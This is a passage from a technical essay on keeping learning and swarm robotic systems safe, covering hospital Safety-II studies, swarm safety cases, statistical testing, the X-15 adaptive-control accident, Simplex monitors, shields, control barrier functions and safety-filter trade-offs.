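One of her real cases is closer to everyday work. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. But this operation was new to the hospital, and the patient needed the medicine. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual handover did not cover it, and the electronic record did not show who was responsible. Everyone assumed somebody else was dealing with it. Investigators used Leveson's methods to examine the problem only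 after three such omissions.

Leveson finds it hard to see what Hollnagel means when he writes that things happen in much the same way whatever the outcome. Her own case illustrates his point fairly well, since the nurse did what had always worked. But the case also supports Leveson's view of the remedy, because studying the nurse's earlier successes would not have revealed that the new operation needed the medicine. Somebody had to ask what the operation changed and then assign the task.

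Safety-III depends on finding the safe boundaries. Leveson concedes that people usually discover them by crossing them, and hazard analysis is supposed to find them sooner. Surfing Complexity, a blog about complex systems, attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how well engineers can predict emergent behaviour. It quotes Leveson's view that they usually can, because they know the design. The blog concludes that depending on human adaptation is both dangerous and inevitable, which seems right for hospitals. Leveson's reasoning is less convincing for a fleet that learns its own routes, because its engineers know how it learns but can't predict everything it will learn.

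### The evidence from hospitals

There is little evidence that Safety-II methods reduce harm. For *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) screened 5,298 records and found 22 relevant articles describing 16 tools. Five of the articles reported no empirical evaluation. Most of the others measured what staff thought of a tool or what it revealed about their work, and few measured results for patients. Six of the seven studies that combined quantitative and qualitative methods did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. The review left out FRAM, which other reviews had already covered.

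One of the better results came from a British children's intensive care unit, where staff who prescribed antibiotics well, or gave new ones promptly, received a report praising what they had done. Antibiotic use fell by 6.5%, but this does not show that fewer patients came to harm. In a Swedish intensive care unit for newborns, staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon to discuss what had gone well. Most comparisons showed no change in the unit's safety culture, although many staff may not have answered the survey.

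Roos, Zwaan and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, observed 40 patients in one Dutch emergency department over three rounds. They recorded how doctors went about each diagnosis, without first sorting the cases into successes and failures. In the first round, for example, only one of ten records contained the information that the referring doctor had given by phone. Doctors, nurses and patient representatives discussed such differences and chose five changes:

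- a template for recording referrals
- a list of approved information sources
- face-to-face supervision by consultants in internal medicine during office hours
- blood samples at triage, the first assessment of how urgent a case is
- the addition of lipase, a test for pancreatic problems, to the standard blood tests

In later observations, staff followed the changes in 67% to 100% of cases. The study cannot show that diagnostic errors fell, because it had no control group and, for half of the patients, the researchers did not know whether the initial diagnosis was correct. But it does show how a hospital might use variation without treating all of it as good. The researchers looked for differences between doctors, and the department then made use of the best practices more consistent.

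Older approaches also lack strong evidence in health care. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018) write in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* that relatively few evaluations of patient-safety work demonstrate convincing reductions in harm. Leveson points to aviation's much better record, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the methods she recommends contributed.

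### Machines that vary

None of these studies tested a machine that learns in operation, and the case for Safety-II was never about machines. Hollnagel and his co-authors accept that technical components either work or fail. In their view, technology can run alone only in fully specified surroundings, and elsewhere people must handle the variation that it cannot. Ale and his co-authors expect artificial intelligence to make systems more variable and less predictable. They think Safety-II may suit the people who operate such systems, but they do not suggest that variation in the machines themselves improves safety.

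People usually know what their work is for. A porter who takes a shortcut knows that the delivery is meant to help patients, so she is unlikely to block a fire exit with her trolley to save a minute, even if nobody has mentioned exits. A robot fleet that learns only from journey times lacks this understanding. If a route saves two minutes but leaves robots queuing across the exit, that route counts as a success and the fleet will use it more often. Leveson's warning about learning from success therefore applies even more strongly to the fleet than to the porter.

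The difference between people and machines is not absolute. The nurse in Leveson's case knew the purpose of her work but did not realise that anything was missing. At Warsaw, the crew did not react to a display showing the tailwind. A computer can check the positions of 40 robots every second without getting tired, which no porter could do.

Leveson applies her conditions for recovery to software controllers as well as people. The fleet might meet them if its map showed the exits, the robots reported their positions promptly and each robot had somewhere else to go. But the engineers would also have to define a blocked exit as a bad result, because the fleet would need a rule, a measurement or suitable training to detect a problem that a porter can often recognise even when nobody has listed it.

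Human variation also tends to start small. If one porter tries a bad shortcut, a colleague may object before the other 39 copy her. Robots that share learned routes might all adopt one on the same night. The hospital could test a new route with two robots first while somebody watches, but this trial would not reveal a queue that forms only when 40 robots use the route.

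## How can an emergent outcome be specified and tested?

A queue that forms only when 40 robots share a route is an unwanted side effect in the delivery fleet, but in swarm robotics engineers rely on interaction between robots to produce the result they want. They give many simple robots the same rules so that the group will do something useful that no line of code describes, such as searching a field. They cannot trace this result to one part in the way DO-178C expects for aircraft software, so they need another way to specify the result and test for it.

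### What engineers mean by emergence

The computer scientist John Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, describes emergence as the idea that complex systems may have qualities different in kind from those of their parts. For example, a gas has a temperature, while its atoms have only velocities. Some definitions also mention surprise, and *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that designers may not have expected such properties. Rushby thinks the surprise mostly reflects ignorance. Traffic jams look emergent until the model includes a rule that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. The jams then follow from how individual cars behave.

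If Rushby is right, whether an outcome counts as emergent depends on what the observer knows, which makes safety requirements about emergence awkward to write. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, also consider the concept subjective, but they define particular group behaviours by measurements. For example, robots are "milling" when they circle a common centre. An observer measures the robots' average speed, then divides the difference between their longest and shortest distances from the centre by the shortest. The robots are milling if the speed is above zero and the ratio is exactly zero.

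For real robots, the ratio would never be exactly zero. If six robots were between 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the centre, it would be 0.1. An engineer would therefore have to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance set, two people can agree on whether the robots are milling, even if only one of them expected it.

### Why correct parts can fail together

Rushby describes two ways in which a system can fail even after engineers have verified its components and everything they required of the whole. First, they may have overlooked a requirement, often because it makes sense only for the whole system. For example, the concept of a collision belongs in a car's safety goal but doesn't apply to its brakes alone, and the concept of a queue doesn't apply to a delivery robot's motor. Second, they may have overlooked an interaction. Components A and B can work well together, and so can A and C, but C might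 disturb what A and B do. Rushby explains that this is why the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

Even a small system can contain an interaction of this kind. *Composing Safe Systems?* (Rushby, 2011) examines a pair of identical processors that receive the same input and compare their answers. An automated search found four kinds of situation in which the pair could give a wrong answer without raising an alarm. In one, both processors work correctly, but the part that distributes the input sends each a different wrong value, and the two values happen to produce the same answer. Engineers can remove the problem by comparing the inputs as well.

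When many robots work together, what people want from the group often differs from what each robot works towards. *Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and Illium, 2024) defines emergent effects as mismatches between the true specification for the whole system and its local approximation. One example is a delivery fleet that learns only from journey times.

Requirements on individual parts sometimes determine how the whole system behaves. Eight drones form 28 pairs, and if every pair stays apart, the swarm has no collisions. But a rule that fewer than 10% of 40 robots may stand still depends on how many have stopped. Without information about the others, a robot cannot determine whether it is the third to stop, which is allowed, or the fourth, which is not.

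### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for building a safety case for a swarm. The process is adapted from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning components that finish training before release. It keeps the six stages of AMLAS but treats emergence, rather than learning, as the main source of difficulty. The paper's example is a cloakroom for events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect jackets, store them in small containers and bring them back.

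1. Scoping: engineers describe the surroundings, the robots' sensors and radio links, and the result they want. They identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as blocked paths, before choosing any algorithm.
2. Safety requirements: they turn the hazards into limits on things they can measure. They set limits for normal operation, for operation with some faulty robots and for the worst acceptable case.
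3. Data: they decide which conditions the tests must cover and how to score them. A box counts as delivered only if all four feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. They also limit what each robot can know. In the cloakroom, robots exchange data only within 5 metres.
4. Emergent behaviour: they choose rules for the individual robots, by hand, by imitating nature or by letting a computer evolve them, and test whether the group does its job.
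5. Verification: they check the swarm against the safety requirements, using a method that suits each one. Faulty wheels are easier to study in simulation or on real robots, while a probabilistic model suits the time that robots spend standing still.
6. Deployment: they install the rules on physical robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and run trials in a controlled area where they can shut down the whole swarm.

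Engineers add to a structured argument at each stage, and the six parts together form the safety case.

The second stage is where the designers' intent moves from the robot to the swarm. These are some of the limits for the cloakroom:

| What engineers measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collisions at more than 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one in a day of faultless operation, or fewer than two with faults |
| Robots stationary for over 10 seconds outside the delivery site | Fewer than 10% of the swarm at any time |
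| Time any robot may go without moving outside the delivery site | 100 seconds |
| Times robots come within 2 metres of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds, or fewer than 20 with faults |
| Robots asking a trained worker for help | Fewer than five at a time |

The swarm can take any route within these limits. As under ISO 21448, the engineers only have to decide whether it stays within them, not whether they intended a new path.

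Percentage limits need care when the counts are small. A limit of fewer than 10% stationary robots allows three in a swarm of 40 but none in a swarm of five. Another requirement allows high-impact collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses communication. One extra collision would stay within that limit only if the swarm already had more than 1,000, but this swarm should have fewer than one a day. The separate limit of fewer than two collisions on a day with faults is easier to test.

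A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but one of them in a 3D simulation of their 4-by-4-metre laboratory. They did not check the rule that the swarm may operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. This omission is significant because the swarm also has speed limits near people, which the robots can obey only if they can locate the people.

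The simulation also fell far short of an event with 10,000 guests, and the paper does not report how many runs the team made or how often the swarm met each limit. Validating a requirement means checking that it is the right one to set, not that the robots satisfy it. The team acknowledges that it has not taken a single example through the whole process, and it does not consider robots that learn individually.

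### Five robots and a fire exit

In a follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of the cloakroom in several ways. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, had to find three carriers in a room 3.7 metres square and take them to a delivery area. They wandered at random and avoided obstacles. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone marked in front of a fire exit, and no more than one at a time was allowed in the amber zone around it.

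The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a more realistic one and five with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. It also used probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates probabilities over all the possible paths of a simplified model instead of running a sample of them. The model had six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding an obstacle during each of these. The team took the model's probabilities from the simulations.

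The robots broke the red-zone rule in both simulators and in the physical trials. For the simple simulation, the model checker produced a counterexample in which a robot entered the zone about 11 seconds after the start. The more realistic simulator and the physical robots gave these average times:

| | Realistic simulation | Physical robots | Physical ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
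| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |

An engineer could have predicted the violation without any of these methods, although their agreement makes it hard to dismiss. Nothing in the robots' rules kept them away from the exit, and the red zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200.

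The bottom row matters more for emergence because it depends on where several robots are at once. Engineers most need a simulator to predict this kind of behaviour, and it is where this simulator was least accurate. With so few trials, though, some of the difference may be chance, and the cameras sometimes lost track of robots, once for nearly 23 seconds.

Model checking is similarly limited because it is exhaustive only for the model. Abeywickrama and colleagues built their model from data averaged over all the trials, which could hide a rare bad run. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), results carried over from the model to the robots' software only while no robot could cross a whole grid square between two scans.

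The model revealed one problem that would have been harder to guess. In the simple simulation, robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were working, and the team warns that the robots could keep dodging one another indefinitely. The limit on stationary robots would not detect this, because robots that keep dodging never stand still. The team plans to add random time limits to the avoidance states, and suggests a radio beacon to keep robots away from the exit.

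### A probabilistic requirement, worked through

One violation is enough to disprove the rule that no robot may ever enter the red zone, but no number of clean runs can prove it. Suppose the engineers install the beacon and adopt a requirement that they can test statistically:

*In a 200-second run with five robots starting at random places in the delivery area, the probability that any robot enters the red zone shall be at most 1%. The engineers must show this with 95% confidence.*

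Testers should count runs instead of seconds, because a robot that is in the zone at one second is probably still there at the next. This means 200 seconds of one run are not 200 independent tests.

The quickest way to meet the requirement is to complete enough runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation were 1%, the chance of *n* clean runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. *SMC-ES* (2026), which describes a way to generate and verify control rules, uses a guarantee of the same form. If the search finds no counterexample, the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence.

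But a test with 299 runs would reject many good swarms. If the true probability of a violation were 0.2%, a fifth of the allowed limit, the swarm would have a 45% chance of at least one violation. With 1,000 runs, the engineers can allow up to four violations, and the same swarm would pass about 95% of the time.

The limit of four comes from asking how likely so few violations would be if the true probability were 1%. The chance of four or fewer is 2.9%, so the engineers can reject 1% at the 95% level. The chance of five or fewer is 6.6%, so they cannot. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives an upper limit for each result:

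| Violations in 1,000 runs | Upper limit on the true probability | Requirement shown? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.47% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.91% | Yes |
| 5 | 1.05% | No |
| 10 | 1.69% | No |

With five violations, the evidence is not yet strong enough to show that the swarm meets the requirement, but it does not show that the swarm breaks it either, since the observed rate is only 0.5%.

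This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend that interval in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) because its confidence level holds whatever the true probability is. Many tools use approximations that lack this property. The textbook Wald interval, for example, gives a margin of error of zero if there are no violations, even after only a few runs. The Okamoto bound is reliable but requires more runs than necessary. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point would take 18,445 runs with this bound.

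Budde and colleagues also warn against adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough, because this makes the stated confidence too high. The engineers should therefore fix the number of runs at 1,000 before they start.

The same calculation shows that a few physical trials can establish little. If all five had finished without a violation, the true probability of a violation could still have been as high as 45%. Ten such runs in the realistic simulator would have left it as high as 26%. Only the simple simulator produced enough runs to support a limit of 1%, so most of the statistical evidence would come from the least realistic source.

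The requirement also allows a high chance of a violation over a long event. A five-hour event contains 90 periods of 200 seconds. If each had an independent 1% chance of a violation, there would be a 60% chance of at least one. The engineers could set a stricter limit, but making it ten times lower would require about ten times as many clean runs, which makes the method impractical for very rare failures.

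### Drone swarms outdoors

Few researchers have tested swarms in realistic conditions. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms, of which only 8% included an outdoor experiment and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

Their own system ran on eight drones. Every half-second, each drone calculates a box that contains all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcasts it. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes. The team sent drones towards the same point to force collisions, and the system detected all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before impact.

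This is much stronger evidence than a simulation would provide, but the same statistics apply. Even if the attempts were independent, which is doubtful for drones flying together, 140 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.1%.

The trials also exposed a problem that the team's simulator, which assumed perfect communication, could not have shown. Outdoors, the drones received only about 60% of the expected messages. Phillips and colleagues calculated that at least one of five consecutive messages would get through 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99). This assumes that losses are independent, but an obstruction lasting a little over two seconds can block all five messages. The drones' computers could in theory have handled checks for 3,968 drones, but the radio network would fail with far fewer.

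Another approach, similar to Harper's advice to isolate AI behind conventional components, is to contain the consequences of the swarm's behaviour instead of specifying it. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate safety monitor on each drone that can override the software coordinating the swarm. For a search-and-rescue mission, it follows aviation practice by setting stricter limits for more severe outcomes. The swarm may fail to find its target up to once in 1,000 hours, but a collision involving several drones must occur less than once in a billion hours.

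The researchers calculate that the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults to meet the safety target for a single drone crashing. They have not yet built the monitor. Each drone would also report the condition of its navigation, propulsion and communications so that others could take over its tasks. Similar reports from 40 hospital robots queuing across a fire exit would show that every robot was working properly, but not that the exit was blocked.

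### Outcomes that nobody thought to measure

The cloakroom requirements make it easy to classify outcomes that somebody has listed, but the published examples set no limit on robots near a fire exit. A swarm could meet every limit in the earlier table while its robots moved back and forth in front of the door. The follow-up team found the violation because it had added a rule about the exit.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem with a feature that worked well in individual cars. The taxis honk if another car reverses too close. CBS News reported that this worked well in the city, according to Waymo, but that taxis in a shared car park honked at one another at 4 a.m. The feature would have passed a test that counted collisions. Waymo had not anticipated how often its taxis would meet in its own car parks, and it changed the software.

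The consequences were more serious during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but so many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and some of the delays added to congestion. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

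AERoS covers this kind of backlog with a requirement that fewer than five robots ask for help at a time. But the requirement doesn't specify what a fifth robot should do if it also needs help. If it waits, it may block a corridor, and if it carries on, it does so without the confirmation its designers thought necessary. To find the problem in simulation, engineers would have needed to include the power cut, the number of cars and the number of people available to answer them.

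Rushby recommends reducing ignorance where possible, and otherwise removing unexpected interactions or limiting their effects. On a computer, engineers can stop one program from writing to another's memory. Robots in a corridor are harder to separate, but the hospital could allow no more than two near any fire exit at once. This limit would prevent a long queue there whatever caused it, though some deliveries would take longer.

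## How can a system that learns in operation be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can limit what a learning system does without predicting what it will learn. They identify the hazards, decide what the system may not do, and add a simpler component to enforce those limits. For example, a rule that no more than two robots may stand near a fire exit applies whatever routes the robots have learned. A 1967 accident to an aircraft that adjusted its own controls showed how much safety depends on which quantity engineers limit.

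### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft released from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to about 261,000 feet. On the way down it went into a spin, recovered, and then broke apart, killing Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe this as the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

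The tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down. The adaptive system therefore kept changing its gain, which determined how far it moved a surface to correct a given rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it worked at the edge of instability:

1. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly.
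2. A filter picked out oscillations near one particular frequency.
3. A circuit compared their size with a preset level.
4. If they were larger than that, the system lowered the gain, and if they were smaller, it raised the gain again.

This was adaptation rather than learning, because a fixed rule determined the gain. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that two kinds of signal could make the mechanism set the gain wrongly. Electrical noise near the chosen frequency resembled an oscillation and drove the gain too low. A very large signal overloaded the electronics and hid the real oscillation, so the gain rose too high. Both happened on Adams's flight.

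The noise began one minute after launch, when the motor of an experiment on the wing started to spark in the thin air. The experiment had caused no trouble on earlier flights at lower altitudes. Low gain alone was not dangerous, because the aircraft still handled acceptably, but the designers had also used the gain to control small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail. The rockets came on when the average gain reached 90% and went off when it fell to 60%. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets were off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off.

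The pilot eventually switched to a separate manual control for the rockets. He had probably misread an instrument with two display modes, and he turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways and began to spin. It recovered at about 120,000 feet. By then, his large commands and the rapid rotation had hidden the oscillation, so the gain was at its maximum just as the air was getting thicker. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees, as fast as they could move. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

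Barshi and his co-authors attribute the break-up to these oscillations, but they don't blame the adaptive system for the whole accident. They think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had abandoned the mission at the first malfunctions. Adams also forgot to switch off the adaptive system when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations. Thompson and Welsh conclude that the system "functioned as designed", though its adaptive feature "cannot be absolved". The accident resembles the one at Warsaw in this respect. The engineers had known about the oscillations and, according to NASA (2015), considered them benign within the control system.

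The gain, a setting inside the controller, had an upper limit, but a limit that suited thin air was far too high for thick air. NASA's 1971 report describes two flights on which pilots briefly lost control of roll for this reason. The designers had limited the gain without accounting for air density, although the danger depended on both.

### Limits on adaptation

NASA borrowed part of the X-15's design for the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, but gave the adaptive part much less freedom. A conventional controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies its commands. As VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain, the multiplier is roughly:

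1 + a correction for sluggish response − a correction for unwanted oscillation

When neither correction applies, the multiplier drifts back to 1. The early design kept it between 0.5 and 2, matching a common guideline that a rocket's controller should stay stable even if its gain halves or doubles. Engineers could therefore examine the worst effects the adaptive part might have without predicting when they would occur. They checked the rocket's stability at both limits and analysed whether changes between them could cause problems.

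On the first Artemis flight, in November 2022, the multiplier stayed within 10% of 1, except in one axis as the boosters burned out, when engineers had expected it to react. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm in normal conditions, but little evidence that it could save a rocket in trouble, because nothing went wrong badly enough to need it. For evidence that it could, NASA relies on simulations and on 95 test runs in which an F/A-18 fighter imitated the rocket.

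Other engineers limit a controller's actions rather than its settings. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe a neural network for jet engines that can keep learning after it enters service. Analysts identify which outputs could be hazardous, then add barriers that allow an action only when certain conditions hold. The network can learn any behaviour that stays within those barriers.

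The right limit may change with the situation. In an aircraft engine, one hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. Kurd and colleagues would keep a 6.6% margin from surge in normal flight, but would accept 1% if the aircraft needed all its thrust to avoid a collision. A fixed limit of 6.6% might then protect the engine but leave the aircraft without enough thrust to avoid the collision. They also found such limits impractical to work out by hand for controllers with many inputs.

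They propose that the system should reassess the risks and change its own limits in flight. This would need a very good model of the engine, and they warn that changing the limits could make the engine's output jump. It seems safer to let the system choose between a few sets of limits that engineers have already approved, as in Diemert and Weber's Type II, although engineers can't approve limits for situations they haven't imagined.

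### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can also leave the learning system alone and control when its commands take effect. In the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a way to test and update new controllers on safety-critical equipment, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three components:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe
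- a simple safe controller, which may do no more than bring the system to a halt
- a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge

In a hospital robot, the high-performance controller might be the software that learns routes and speeds, and the safe controller might brake in a straight line. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts where the robot would be afterwards and checks that the safe controller could still stop it from there. If the check fails, the safe controller takes over; otherwise the command goes through. The monitor checks ahead because braking would come too late if it waited until the robot was about to hit somebody.

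This keeps the robot safe if the prediction is right, because the robot starts in a position from which it can stop and every permitted command leads to another such position. Engineers have to verify the safe controller, the monitor and the prediction, but not the learned software. The argument still holds if that software changes, as long as the change cannot affect the safe controller or the monitor.

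The drawback is that the monitor may intervene when there is no danger. A safe controller usually works in more situations than engineers can prove it does, and the monitor has to treat the unproven ones as unsafe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that reduces this problem by switching between several safe controllers to suit the situation. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour was in charge.

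### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, point out that such a system has to try undesirable actions as well as desirable ones. A robot that learns beside people could therefore hurt somebody before it learns not to. Even a robot that copies a safe demonstration may move differently, because its hand and grip differ from a person's.

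A shield is a component that removes unsafe actions before the learning system can carry them out. To build one, engineers write down the safety rule and a simplified model of how the system moves. They then work backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the system might be unable to avoid a forbidden one.

Suppose two robots are already near a fire exit, where the limit is two, and a third is about to enter a corridor that leads only there. Entering the corridor would not break that limit. But if the corridor is too narrow to turn round in, and the robot cannot stop there without blocking beds, it will soon have no permitted action left. The shield therefore has to reject the turn into the corridor. The robot can still try any other route, so it keeps learning, but from fewer choices.

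During operation, a shield only has to check the current situation, as a position monitor does, but it still depends on its model. If the model wrongly represents the corridor as wide enough to turn in, the shield will let the robot enter.

### How fast may the robot go?

To keep movement within safe limits, engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that turns the state of the system, x, into a single number. The number is positive inside the safe limits, zero at the edge and negative outside.

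A delivery robot gives a simple example. It can brake at 2 m/s², an obstacle stands 3 metres ahead, and the robot must stop at least 0.5 metres short of it. A robot travelling at speed v needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, and it has 2.5 metres available:

v²/4 ≤ 2.5, so v ≤ √10, or about 3.2 m/s

This assumes that the brakes work instantly. If the robot takes half a second to detect the obstacle and respond, it covers another 0.5v metres first:

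0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 2.5, so v ≤ √11 − 1, or about 2.3 m/s

The delay lowers the limit by more than a quarter. If the engineers forgot about it and allowed the first speed, the robot would travel 1.6 metres before it began to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 2.1 m/s. Other conditions matter just as much:

| Conditions, with the obstacle 3 m away | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| No delay | 3.2 m/s |
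| Delay of 0.2 s | 2.8 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 2.3 m/s |
| Delay of 1 s | 1.7 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s, and a wet floor that halves the braking | 1.8 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s, and the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

To turn the first of these limits into a barrier function, engineers subtract the margin and the stopping distance from the distance to the obstacle, d:

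h = d − 0.5 − v²/4

They then require the robot to choose its acceleration so that h never falls too quickly:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. Far from the obstacle, h can fall quickly, but it can fall only slowly as it approaches zero and cannot fall at all once it gets there. So if h starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative.

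For this robot, h falls because the obstacle gets closer and rises when the robot slows down. If a is the acceleration, the rate of change of h is −v − va/2. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes a ≤ 2h/v − 2. With α(h) = 2h, it becomes a ≤ 4h/v − 2. At 2 m/s, the results are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration if α(h) = h | Highest acceleration if α(h) = 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.5 | 0.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
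| 3 m | 1.5 | −0.5 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.5 | −1.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

Negative numbers mean braking. The first version brakes earlier and more gently, while the second lets the robot move freely for longer and then brakes harder. Both end at 2 m/s², the most the brakes can provide, so the robot can always meet the condition. A safety filter applies the condition many times a second. If the learned controller outputs an acceleration within the limit, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed acceleration.

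The guarantee depends on how accurate the measurements are and how well the brakes perform. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports robot trials in which the barrier value briefly went negative and the physical safety margin prevented a collision. The extra half-metre in the delivery robot's limit serves the same purpose.

### What does intervention cost?

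Safety filters reduce some kinds of failure and cause others. For *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand turned a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass to set positions. The researchers gave it 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours, with and without a filter meant to prevent drops. The filter cut the number of drops, but the hand also reached fewer of its goals:

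| Controller and accuracy required | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Controller using the object's measured state, coarse | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Controller using the object's measured state, precise | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Controller using depth images, coarse | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Controller using depth images, precise | 38.3% | 31.8% |

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the object. Few people would accept it for the rubber duck.

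Safety filters can reduce a robot's task completion much more when people are nearby. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared two filters on a robot that had learned its task from demonstrations. With a person in the workspace, the robot completed the task 43% of the time under a control barrier function and 80% under a filter that slowed it along its planned path. The barrier function pushed the robot sideways, away from danger, often into positions that its training had not covered and from which it could not recover.

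Slowing down along the path does not help if somebody stays in the way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) therefore lets the filter push the robot off its path and trains the robot on demonstrations that complete the task by several routes. Engineers can also improve the filter, because making the smallest correction at each moment does not always give the smallest correction overall. A driver who steers early, for example, needs to turn the wheel less. Autenrieb and Spiller (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a neural network to estimate how much correction each choice would lead to later. In simulated collision avoidance from 100 starting positions, this halved the average total correction. The safety condition stayed fixed, so a poor estimate would make the filter less efficient but not less safe.

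These experiments tested how filters affect already-trained controllers. A system that kept learning might recover some of the lost performance by adapting to the filter, but it might also come to rely on the filter. If the hospital rewards its robots only for speed, the reward does not teach them to slow down before the filter makes them.

Suppose the filter fails to act once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If 40 robots each need it twice a day, it will fail about once every three and a half years. If they learn to drive at the filter's limit and each needs it 500 times a day, it will fail about once every five days. The hospital should therefore count the interventions and penalise the learning system for each one, even when it works.

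### Foundation models in physical systems

Researchers now want to apply the same approach to machines that contain foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many different tasks. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues published a research agenda for such machines, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They think full verification of a general-purpose model is technically a long way off, and propose separating the model's "capability" from its "authority". The model can suggest actions, but these take effect only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation hold.

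A hospital robot built in this way might receive the spoken instruction "Take this to Ward 6, but keep away from the children's ward." It would then work as follows:

1. A foundation model turns the instruction and the camera images into an explicit description of objects, positions and places to avoid, with an estimate of how certain each item is.
2. Planning software uses the description to propose a route and a speed.
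3. A monitor compares the proposal with limits that engineers have verified.
4. A shield blocks or changes a single unsafe action. If the problem is more serious, such as a camera that no longer gives reliable images, a simple safe controller takes over.

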